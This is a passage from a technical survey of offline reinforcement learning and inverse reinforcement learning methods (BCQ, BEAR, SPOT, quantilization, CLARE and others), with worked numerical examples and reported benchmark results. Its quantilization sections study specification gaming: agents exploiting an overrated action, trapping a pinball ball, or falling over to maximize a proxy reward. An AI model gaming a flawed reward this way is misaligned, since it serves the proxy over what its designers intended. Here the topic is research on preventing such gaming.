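Fujimoto and colleagues built **BCQ** (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) on their constrained Q-learning theorem. The algorithm avoids computing densities by training a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that generates new samples resembling its training data, to propose actions like the demonstrated ones. It draws $n$ proposals, uses another network to adjust each by at most $\Phi$ to raise its estimated value, and takes the proposal with the highest value. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ is behavior cloning. As $n$ grows and $\Phi$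 expands to the full range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ therefore has no fixed floor, and the actions it excludes depend on how many times it draws. Suppose the generator perfectly reproduces the demonstrator in the four-action example and BCQ makes no adjustments. With 10 draws, the policy takes D 1% of the time and earns 1.85. With 100 draws, it takes D 9.5% of the time and earns 0.86, and with 1,000 draws it earns −5.59. Allowing adjustments adds another risk, since the adjusting network can move each proposal toward nearby actions whose value is overestimated.

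Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated robots with hand-written rewards. In one test, the data consisted of 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did far better than this noisy demonstrator, while cloning and standard deep reinforcement learning did badly. Cloning did best when the expert data had no added noise.

Other early tests were less favorable. Kumar and colleagues used data from partly trained policies, again with hand-written rewards, and found that BCQ often performed about as well as a clone. It did poorly on data from a random policy. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline algorithms trained on data from a single policy failed to outperform that policy. The noisy expert was probably an easier case, because good actions were common in its log and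 bad ones were scattered at random.

Kumar and colleagues' alternative, **BEAR** (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a few actions drawn from the new policy with a few drawn from a model of the demonstrator. MMD adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. It detects differences in how often actions are chosen when there are many samples, but Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with only a few, it behaves roughly as though the demonstrator chose evenly among all the actions in its repertoire. This is close to what a support constraint requires. BEAR keeps the average MMD over states below 0.05.

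BEAR beat BCQ by wide margins on the data from partly trained policies. Replacing MMD with a KL constraint made results worse on those data, even after tuning by hand, and estimating MMD from four samples worked slightly better than using ten. This fits the idea that matching proportions is needlessly strict. But MMD's behavior with few samples has only been observed in experiments, not proved, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how to match supports robustly in high-dimensional continuous action spaces. In the BRAC experiments, also from 2019, none of the divergences tested was consistently best.

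A more direct approach is to estimate the density and penalize the policy where it is low. **SPOT** (supported policy optimization), by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the requirement that the policy's action have a density above $\epsilon$ in every state. That is one constraint per state, and there may be infinitely many states, so SPOT requires only that the average log-density stay above $\log\epsilon$. It then turns this requirement into a penalty. The policy outputs one action $\pi(s)$ per state and maximizes

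$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda \log \hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi(s)\mid s)\,\big]$$

where a VAE supplies the estimated density $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ here is the weight on that density.

Both simplifications weaken the constraint. Suppose the average log-density over 100 states must be at least −1. A policy could meet this constraint by taking actions with log-density 0 in 99 states and, in the last, an action with log-density −99, which the demonstrator would virtually never take.

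The penalty also affects the choice among actions inside the support. In the four-action example, using probabilities for densities, the policy prefers B to D when $\lambda$ exceeds $3/\log 300$, or 0.53, and prefers B to A when $\lambda$ is below $1/\log 2$, or 1.44. Between these values it takes B and earns 2, as it would with a floor. But if the learned reward for D were 50, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 7.7 to exclude D. The policy would then choose A because A is more common than B, so no setting of $\lambda$ would give B.

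*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this objection to SPOT and proposes a penalty that is a constant $\lambda$ outside the estimated support and zero inside it. In the example, any constant above 48 would exclude the 50-point version of D without favoring A over B. Someone still has to decide where the support ends, and the density model still has to classify D correctly.

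When Wu and colleagues replaced the VAE that SPOT uses as its density model with a Gaussian clone, performance fell, especially on maze tasks and on logs that mixed a mediocre policy's actions with an expert's. With the VAE, SPOT scored 773 in total on nine datasets of simulated walking robots, against 698.5 for the best earlier method they listed. On six maze datasets it came second, with 360 against 392 for the top method. The rewards were hand-written, and the team chose $\lambda$ by running candidate policies in the real environment. In the same study, BEAR performed poorly and kept the policy only loosely within the demonstrator's actions.

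Methods that make value estimates pessimistic for unfamiliar actions can act as a support constraint too, without estimating the set explicitly.

### Cloning the better part of the log

Another family of methods trains the policy only on actions that are actually in the log, and gives more weight to those with higher values. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, weight each recorded action by the exponential of its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the demonstrator's average in that state:

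$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average value of the demonstrator's actions in state $s$. The ideal policy under this loss is the same as the KL optimum, with the demonstrator's values in the exponent, but training differs. A method that optimizes the penalty directly uses the value network to score whatever action the policy proposes. Weighted cloning never does this during the policy update, so an overrated action that is missing from the log does not directly affect the policy. The trained policy can still give such an action some probability by generalizing from others.

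In the four-action example, a log of 100 choices usually lacks D, in which case weighted cloning safely moves toward B. If D does appear, its advantage of 3.8 gives it a weight of about 1,980 at $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 4.9 for B. If the log contained each action in exactly the demonstrator's proportions, the policy would take D 51% of the time and earn −4.26, as it would under the KL penalty.

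Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones destabilize training. The cap also protects against errors like the one at D. With a cap of 20, the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ takes D only 1% of the time and earns 1.65. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weights for B and D reach the cap while those for A and C vanish. The policy then chooses B and D in the demonstrator's proportions, 300 to 1, and earns 1.96.

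Using the advantage also helps when the reward is learned, because adding the same amount to the values of all actions in a state does not change their advantages. In TD3+BC, such a shift changed the strength of the constraint. The scale of the reward still matters, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

Peng and colleagues tested the method offline, using hand-written rewards and logs of a million steps per task. It matched or beat the policies that had produced the data. It did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, though its algorithm is much simpler than theirs.

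*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) discards the worse actions and clones the rest, instead of weighting them. For each state in the log, the algorithm samples actions from a clone of the demonstrator, estimates their values, and sets a threshold that a fraction $\tau$ of those values fall below. It keeps the recorded action only if its estimated value is above the threshold. With $\tau = 0.9$, it keeps about 10% of the log. If every estimate is exact, the resulting policy gives each action above the threshold the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)/(1-\tau)$ and every other action zero.

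The filter uses only the order of the values within a state, so shifting or rescaling the learned reward does not change which actions it keeps. This makes $\tau$ easier to interpret than $\beta$ when nobody knows the right units for the reward.

This method leaves a smaller dataset to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement over the demonstrator. It includes an estimation error term that grows roughly as $1/(1-\tau)^{3/2}$ if the underlying errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Raising $\tau$ from 0.7 to 0.99 multiplies that term by about 160. They say the bound is probably too pessimistic about how much the states visited change. On D4RL, which uses hand-written rewards, the method was competitive with the best algorithms of the time.

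### Quantilization

The policy that results from this filter had already appeared in AI safety research, with a different purpose. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilization* to limit the harm from an objective that leaves out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

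A $q$-quantilizer ranks the demonstrator's actions by the learned reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the demonstrator's probability, and samples from them in proportion to how often the demonstrator takes each one. When $q = 1$, it matches the demonstrator. As $q$ approaches zero, it always picks the highest-ranked action that the demonstrator ever takes.

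In the four-action example, the ranking is D, B, A, C. For $q = 0.1$, the top tenth of the probability consists of all of D's 0.001 and 0.099 of B's 0.3. Dividing by 0.1 gives D a probability of 0.01 and B 0.99.

| $q$ | How often it takes D | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (demonstrator) | 0.1% | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.61 | 1.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.33% | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.03 | 1.88 |
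| 0.01 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 5.00 | −10.00 |

The best value of $q$ is 0.301, which keeps only B and D. Exploitation begins when $q$ falls below about 0.015. At $q = 0.3$, the quantilizer has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the demonstrator. A KL-penalized policy with the same divergence takes D about a fifth of the time and earns −0.7. The quantilizer does better because it uses only D's rank, while the KL formula multiplies D's odds by the exponential of D's inflated reward.

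The cutoff has to be a fraction of the demonstrator's probability. In the example, a rule that instead picks among all actions whose learned reward is within 10% of the maximum would pick D every time.

**No action becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier.** Write $\pi_q$ for the quantilizer. It treats actions in three ways. An action ranked above the cutoff gets probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q$, which is exactly $1/q$ times its old probability. An action below the cutoff gets zero. The action $a^*$ at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains:

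$$\pi_q(a^*) = 1 - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a\ \text{above}\ a^*}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

By the definition of the cutoff, $a^*$ and the actions above it together have a probability of at least $q$ under the demonstrator. So

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*) \ \ge\ q - \sum_{a\ \text{above}\ a^*}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

and dividing by $q$ shows that $\pi_q(a^*) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*)/q$. The limit therefore holds for every action.

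**Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the demonstrator's.** Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm from each action, measured in any way, whether or not anyone has written it down. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]$$

If the demonstrator crashes on one trip in 10,000, a quantilizer that ranks whole trips with $q = 0.1$ crashes on at most one in 1,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what causes the crashes. In the example, suppose the harm is the amount by which the learned reward overrates an action, which is 15 at D and zero elsewhere. The demonstrator's average harm is 0.015, so the quantilizer's average harm is at most $0.015/0.1 = 0.15$. Its actual average harm is $0.01\times 15$, also 0.15, so nobody could prove a tighter limit without further assumptions.

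A floor $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's probability for each permitted action also caps harm. A policy that always takes one permitted action takes it at most $1/\epsilon$ times as often as the demonstrator does, so a floor of 0.01 limits harm to 100 times the demonstrator's, the same as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. In the example, the policy with the floor earns 2 and the quantilizer earns 0.80, but only because the harmful action happens to be rare. If the learned reward were badly wrong about C, which the demonstrator takes 9.9% of the time, the floor would still let the policy take C every time.

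Among all policies that obey the $1/q$ cap for every possible kind of harm, the quantilizer also gets the most learned reward. Let $c$ be 1 for a single action and 0 for the rest. The cap then limits that action to at most $1/q$ times its probability before optimization, and the same argument applies to every other action. A policy gets the most reward within these limits by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

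### When imitation or maximization has the better guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilization is the best choice. An action's *hidden reward* is its true reward minus its learned reward. The designer doesn't know the hidden reward, but assumes that its average over the demonstrator's actions is at least $-k$. In other words, the demonstrator mostly avoids the mistakes that the learned reward overlooks. Carey asks which policy has the highest true reward in the worst case consistent with that assumption. The answer depends on what hidden rewards are possible.

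If the learned reward never underrates an action, hidden rewards are zero or negative. Taylor proved that some quantilizer then has the best guarantee, which is its learned reward minus $k/q$. In the worst case, all the harm falls on the action whose probability the policy has multiplied most, and a quantilizer gets the most learned reward for any given limit on that multiplication. The best $q$ depends on $k$. In the example, $k$ is 0.015 and the best $q$ is 0.301. If the designer could only be sure that $k$ was at most 0.5, the best $q$ would be about 0.9, which drops C and changes little else. If the designer could only be sure that $k$ was at most 1.3, imitation would have the best guarantee.

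Carey extends the result to learned rewards that underrate actions by at most $c$. Quantilization still has the best guarantee, but the guarantee falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$, because underrated actions can offset a harmful one in the demonstrator's average. If the learned reward underrates A, B and C by one point each, D could have a hidden reward of −999 and the demonstrator's average hidden reward would still be zero.

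If hidden rewards have a lower limit of $-c$ but no upper limit, maximization guarantees the highest learned reward minus $c$, and imitation guarantees the demonstrator's learned reward minus $k$. Carey proves that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two figures, so a quantilizer between the two has no advantage. In the example $c$ is 15, so maximization guarantees −10 and imitation guarantees 1.19. If $c$ were 2, maximization would guarantee 3 and be the better choice.

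If there is no limit on how harmful an action could be or how much unnoticed benefit it could have, only imitation has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrator and another less often. The action it takes more often could be disastrous, and the one it takes less often could have a great unnoticed benefit. The harm and benefit could cancel out in the demonstrator's average. For example, a nurse's habit of chatting with patients might have such a benefit, if the learned reward treats it as wasted time.

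It is hard to say which case applies to a reward learned from demonstrations, since a fitted network's estimates can be too high or too low. The cap on harm holds whichever case applies, but it covers only harm from actions the policy takes. A quantilizer can also lose value by leaving out something useful that the demonstrator did.

Carey also points out a problem with methods that output a single action. When actions are continuous, the demonstrator takes any exact action with probability zero, so a policy that always takes one action raises that action's probability by an unlimited factor. An adversary choosing the true reward could make that action arbitrarily harmful. This applies to any algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation, including TD3+BC and SPOT. The worst case is extreme, because in many physical tasks the true reward changes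 gradually, so a steering angle very near a safe one is also safe. But a designer who relies on this gradual change is making an assumption about the true reward that a quantilizer doesn't need.

If the designer quantilizes each step of a multi-step task separately, the multipliers compound. Suppose harm requires three rare actions in a row. At $q = 0.1$, each action may become ten times as likely, so the sequence may become 1,000 times as likely. Ranking whole episodes keeps the cap at $1/q$, but the log must then contain enough episodes for the top fraction to be worth copying.

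### Three tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. The proxy rewards were hand-written, so the tests show how quantilization performs with a flawed reward, but not with a reward learned from the same demonstrations.

| Task | Human trajectories | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
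| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score, minus a charge for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

For each task, Carey ranked the trajectories by proxy reward, kept the best fraction $q$, and trained a clone on them. Carey compared this clone with one trained on all the trajectories and with a reinforcement learning agent trained in the simulator to maximize the proxy.

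The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks. Their results against plain imitation were much weaker. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than the imitation clone, but those with larger $q$ hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the clone. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more favorable than these results.

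In theory, Video Pinball should have been the best case, because it was the only task in which the proxy could never underrate a trajectory. Carey notes that the theory assumes an exact quantilizer, while the experiments had only samples of human play and a network that imitated them imperfectly. The amount of data probably also mattered. The top 1% contains about 38 trajectories in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering $q$ did not reliably raise even the proxy score, which suggests that the clones failed to reproduce the play they were trained on. Hopper's proxy was also helpful, because people who leaned further forward tended to do better.

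### Does a quantilizer add anything to the model it samples from?

A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw $1/q$ actions from a clone and keep the one with the highest learned reward. One objection is that this adds little to the clone, because it can't find an action that the clone would almost never produce. Lowering $q$ makes better actions available, but it raises the limit on expected harm in the same proportion. If a task needs an idea that the clone produces once in a million draws, $q$ must be about one in a million, and the limit becomes about a million times the demonstrator's expected harm.

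The guarantee is also relative to the clone. If the clone sometimes produces harmful actions that the learned reward scores highly, ranking will favor them. For instance, a language model that imitates human experts may occasionally imitate someone who is persuasive but wrong, and selecting the most impressive of many answers makes the model more likely to return that one.

Defenders of quantilization accept most of this, but reply that it should be compared with maximizing the same reward, since it was never meant to make the clone safer. On this view, quantilization is for cases where the demonstrator is already safe and the task needs only a little selection. The four-action example is such a case. Moving from the demonstrator to $q = 0.3$ gains 0.77 of the 0.81 points available, and the probability of D is still only 1 in 300.

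## How do offline inverse reinforcement learning methods build in the constraint?

KL penalties, support constraints and quantilizers all leave the learned reward unchanged. An algorithm that infers the reward and trains the policy together can instead apply the constraint while learning the reward, by making the reward conservative.

Most offline methods adapt *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which alternates between a policy step and a reward step. In the policy step, the policy learns to score well on the current reward, with a bonus for acting randomly. In the reward step, the algorithm raises the reward for what the demonstrator did and lowers it for what the policy did. In the four-action example, the harmful action D starts with a learned reward of 5. A softmax policy would take D 93% of the time, while the demonstrator takes it 0.1% of the time, so the next reward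 step lowers D's reward sharply. The algorithm converges when the policy takes each action as often as the demonstrator does.

The loop corrects the error at D under the assumption that the demonstrator avoids an action because it is worse. That assumption also implies that B is worse than A, so a policy that matches the demonstrator perfectly earns only the demonstrator's return.

When there is only one decision, the algorithm can compute how often the policy takes each action, but over many steps it also has to work out which states the policy reaches. It can't run the policy offline, so it has to rely on a learned model of the environment or on values estimated from the logged data, and both become unreliable away from that data. If the model wrongly predicts where an action leads, the reward step corrects behavior that would never occur and misses errors the policy would actually make.

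*Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) distinguishes two ways to make value estimates conservative: penalizing the reward and changing the value updates. A method can therefore build caution into the reward or the value estimates, as well as the policy. The choice matters most when someone reuses the reward, for example to train a policy for a different vehicle. Caution in the reward carries over, but the new training has to supply any caution that was in the value estimates or the policy.

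### CLARE: a cautious reward

Yue and colleagues put most of the caution in the reward. Their algorithm, CLARE, uses a log from an expert and, usually, a second log of lower-quality behavior. It fits a dynamics model to both, then repeats two steps. The reward step minimizes

$$L(r) = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_D}[w\,r] + Z\,\psi(r), \qquad Z = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_D}[w]$$

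Here $\hat\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure inside the dynamics model, $\rho_E$ is the distribution of steps in the expert's log, and $\rho_D$ is the distribution of steps in both logs combined. The first term lowers the reward on simulated steps, and the second raises it on the expert's steps. The third raises it on logged steps whose weight $w(s,a)$ is positive and lowers it on those whose weight is negative. The last term, $\psi$, penalizes large rewards. If every weight is zero, this is ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning inside a learned model.

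The policy step runs standard reinforcement learning in the model for a few updates and adds a cloning loss on some of the logged actions. Yue and colleagues say that this loss has no theoretical guarantee but speeds up training.

For finite environments, they prove that the loop seeks a policy whose occupancy in the model is close to the mixture

$$\frac{\rho_E + w\,\rho_D}{Z}$$

apart from the effect of the randomness bonus. The choice of $\psi$ determines how the loop measures closeness, and a squared penalty gives the chi-squared divergence. Suppose the two logs are equally long and every weight is 1. The target is then 75% expert behavior and 25% lower-quality behavior.

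In practice, the weights depend on how well the model predicts each step. The model is an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state as a bell curve, and the uncertainty of a step is the largest spread that any network predicts. A large spread can also mean that the environment is random there. If the uncertainty of an expert step exceeds a threshold $u$, CLARE removes that step from the target and divides its share equally among all logged steps below the threshold, whichever log they came from. If 40% of the expert's steps exceed the threshold, and 99% of the steps below it come from the lower-quality log, then almost 40% of the target is lower-quality behavior.

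**The bound on the gap to the expert.** Write $\bar J$ for the average true reward per step, with later steps discounted, and suppose the true reward lies between −1 and 1. Yue and colleagues prove that

$$\bar J(\pi_E) - \bar J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(T,\hat T)\big] + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\rho_\pi,\rho_E) + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_E,\rho_E^{\text{true}})$$

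TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The first term is the model $\hat T$'s error in predicting the real dynamics $T$, averaged over the steps the policy takes in the model. The second is the policy's distance from the expert's log, and the third is the log's distance from the expert's true long-run behavior.

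The learned reward does not appear in the bound, so a policy whose occupancy is close to the expert's earns nearly the same true reward, however wrong the learned reward is elsewhere. But the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the model error is multiplied by 198, so an average error of 0.01 adds 1.98 to the bound, while the gap itself can't exceed 2.

The bound is more useful for choosing the weights. Moving a small share $\delta$ of the policy's occupancy from an expert step to another step adds at most $2\delta$ to the second term. It reduces the first term by $198\delta$ times the difference between the two steps' model errors, so the move is worthwhile only if 198 times that difference exceeds 2. The ideal target keeps the expert's steps except where the model's error is much larger than its minimum. The true model error is unknown, so the practical version uses the threshold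 $u$ instead.

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. CLARE learned its reward from demonstrations, and they used the simulator's hand-written reward only to score the final policies. Each run used 10,000 logged steps.

| Robot | Expert data's score | Cloning, expert steps only | CLARE, expert steps only | CLARE, half from a mediocre policy | CLARE, half from a random policy |
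|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 1,666 | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 1,436 | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 1,798 | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 242 | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 |

CLARE beat cloning in all twelve comparisons. It lost to another method only on Hopper with expert data alone, where IQ-Learn, which infers the reward from a learned value function, scored 2,854. When half the data came from the mediocre policy, CLARE scored within 5% of that policy's score on every robot except Hopper. This fits the theorem about the mixture, but CLARE scored almost the same on Ant and Half-Cheetah with expert data alone, so something else may have limited its scores on those two robots.

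Lowering $u$, which makes CLARE more conservative, generally improved its scores. The effect differed between tasks, so Yue and colleagues treat $u$ as a setting to tune. They also trained a new policy in the real simulator with the learned reward. Training was more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to the conservatism built into the learned reward.

### Offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning

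Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, look for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. For each candidate reward, they assume a policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + U(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

inside a learned dynamics model. $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, or randomness, and $U$ is a negative number that grows in size with the model's uncertainty. One version of $U$ is minus the same largest-spread measure that CLARE uses. CLARE uses the measure to decide which steps to reward, whereas this method, Offline ML-IRL, charges the policy for it at every simulated step. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. Each update raises the reward along an expert episode and lowers it along a simulated one.

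The dynamics model has to be accurate only where the expert goes. The best policy satisfies $\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s) = \log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}$, and

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V(s')]$$

The log-likelihood of an expert episode is the discounted sum of $Q - V$ over its steps. Each $Q$ includes the model's prediction of the next state's $V$. If these predictions were perfect, they would cancel the $V$ terms of the later states, leaving only the rewards, the penalties and the value of the first state. Otherwise, the sum also includes the difference between the model's predictions and the real next states, which arises only at steps the expert takes. Zeng and colleagues therefore maximize the sum without this difference, and bound the resulting error by the average model error on the expert's steps. CLARE's bound instead depends on the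 model error along the learned policy's simulated path.

They also prove a guarantee for rewards that are linear in known features. If the expert is the best policy for one of these rewards in the penalized model, then with enough data the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi)$, averaged over the expert's states, is small. Behavior cloning minimizes the same quantity directly, so this guarantee alone is no reason to prefer the method to cloning.

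The penalty can also distort the learned reward. The policy depends only on the sum $r + U$, so a flexible enough reward network can cancel the penalty. If the penalty for an action is −3, the likelihood is highest when the reward for that action is three points higher than it would be without the penalty. Anyone who later used this reward without the penalty would overrate the actions the model was most uncertain about. Zeng and colleagues tested reuse by labeling a second log with a reward learned from the first. The resulting policy did about as well as learning directly from the second log, but they trained it with MOPO, an offline algorithm that subtracts its own uncertainty penalty.

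The main experiments used 5,000 expert demonstrations to infer the reward and a separate log to fit the dynamics model. "Medium" logs come from a mediocre policy, and "medium-expert" logs add expert data. The scores again use the simulator's hand-written reward.

| Robot | Expert | Cloning | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | CLARE, medium | CLARE, medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
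| HalfCheetah | 12,175 | 4,472 | 7,641 | 11,231 | 841 | 623 |
| Hopper | 3,512 | 2,801 | 2,453 | 3,347 | 3,015 | 3,350 |
| Walker2d | 5,384 | 2,329 | 3,989 | 4,201 | 237 | 959 |

Offline ML-IRL did best when its log covered the expert's behavior, as the theory predicts. On Hopper with the medium log, it did worse than behavior cloning. Part of its advantage elsewhere may come from the additional log, since the cloned policies were trained only on the expert demonstrations.

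CLARE did far worse here than in its own paper, where it scored almost 5,000 on both Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with 10,000 expert steps. Zeng and colleagues explain that when expert data are scarce and other data plentiful, CLARE matches the combined log instead of the expert. This is plausible because CLARE redistributes the weight of uncertain expert steps. But researchers with a competing method ran this test, and baseline scores are sensitive to tuning. For example, cloning scored 242 on Half-Cheetah in one paper and 4,472 in the other.

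### Conservative values inside the loop

Jarboui and Perchet made the value estimates cautious by using COMBO, an offline algorithm that lowers the estimated values of simulated steps and raises those of logged steps. They also trained a network to generate the states and actions that the current policy would produce, which the reward step compared with the expert's data. On several simulated tasks, their policies outperformed behavioral cloning and methods that infer the reward once and keep it fixed.

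Yue and colleagues tried a simpler method, using COMBO as the policy step of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With expert data alone, it scored 23 on Walker2d, against CLARE's 4,991, and did almost as badly on the other robots. Conservative value estimates are evidently not sufficient in every implementation. But Yue and colleagues included this baseline to show the weakness of the naive approach, so they may not have tuned it as well as their own method.

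Park's BiCQL-ML uses conservative Q-learning (CQL), which needs no dynamics model. CQL adds a penalty to the usual error in the value estimate:

$$\kappa\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The first part pushes down the values of all actions, especially the highest, and the second pushes up the values of logged actions. If the values form a table and the error term is half the squared error, setting the derivative to zero gives

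$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \kappa\left(\frac{\pi_Q(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax policy for these values and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the behavior in the log. An action loses value in proportion to how much more often the softmax policy would take it than the log does.

In the four-action example, with the learned reward held fixed and $\kappa = 1$, the values of A, B, C and D become about 1.3, 1.4, −0.1 and −2.6. A policy that takes the highest-valued action chooses B, the best action, even though D's learned reward is still 5. If $\kappa$ is too large or too small, the policy chooses a worse action, such as A at $\kappa = 2$ or D at $\kappa = 0.005$.

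BiCQL-ML alternates between estimating conservative values for the current reward and updating the reward to fit those values. Park notes that the likelihood of the expert's actions gives no direct signal for the second step, because the values are fixed while the reward changes. The algorithm instead fits the reward by regression to

$$Q(s,a) - \gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}$$

Without the CQL penalty, this target would equal the current reward once the values had converged, and the loop would learn nothing. The penalty therefore carries the information from the demonstrations into the reward, as well as adding caution. In the tabular case, each round lowers the reward for an action by $\kappa(\pi_Q/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)$, so the loop stops only when the softmax policy matches the logged behavior.

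Park proves that the loop converges to a reward under which the expert is optimal, provided that each round shrinks the differences between candidate rewards and that the demonstrations are informative enough to identify the reward. In experiments on four simulated robots with one expert episode, BiCQL-ML did better than cloning and two imitation methods on three of the robots. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, it did slightly worse than ValueDICE, one of the imitation methods. Park did not compare it with CLARE or Offline ML-IRL. Park also evaluated the finished reward by training a policy on it in the simulator, with new trials, so the results don't show what happens when a policy optimizes that reward offline.

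*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that conservative value estimates alone do not make a learned reward safe. It recommends reporting performance on the original task and testing the effects of changing the reward and constraining the policy separately.

### Pessimism to save trials

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) also uses offline reinforcement learning for the policy step, but the method as a whole is online. After each policy step, it runs the policy in the environment, adds the new data to the log and updates the reward. It uses pessimism mainly to reduce the number of trials.

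A tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step illustrates the problem. The expert always goes left. The learned reward gives one point for reaching the expert's endpoint and, by mistake, one point for reaching another endpoint. An ordinary learner has to search the tree to find the reward, and a tree with 20 steps has more than a million endpoints. An offline algorithm gives "right" a low value because it never appears in the expert's data, so the policy goes left without searching.

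Wu and colleagues conclude that the values should be cautious, because an ordinary learner will still try every path even if the reward is low everywhere off the expert's path. This argument depends on the need to limit real trials. An offline algorithm makes none, so the tree example is a much weaker reason to prefer cautious values to a cautious reward in the offline case.

They tested four offline algorithms on four simulated robots, again inferring the reward from demonstrations. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the method reached 90% of the expert's score in fewer rounds than a standard algorithm that also had the expert's data. With CQL on Walker2d, it took 107 rounds instead of 597. On a maze task, the method reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for the standard algorithm.

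New trials also let the learner recover from its own mistakes. When the simulator replaced 1% of HalfCheetah's actions with random ones, the method reached 107% of the expert's score, while cloning reached 78%. Wu and colleagues caution that pessimism may be the wrong approach if the policy can't reproduce the expert, for instance because the expert saw something the learner can't see. The learner might then need a different route to the same goal.

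### Reading a reward off a clone

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start with the policy instead of the reward. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty turns a reference policy and a reward into a new policy. Their method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), runs the formula backward. It treats a clone $q$ as the new policy and a uniform distribution $p$ as the reference, and reads off the reward

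$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. The clone is optimal for this reward by construction. In tasks with many steps, the log-ratio differs from the reward that the formula implies only by a function $\Phi$ of the kind that leaves the best policy unchanged.

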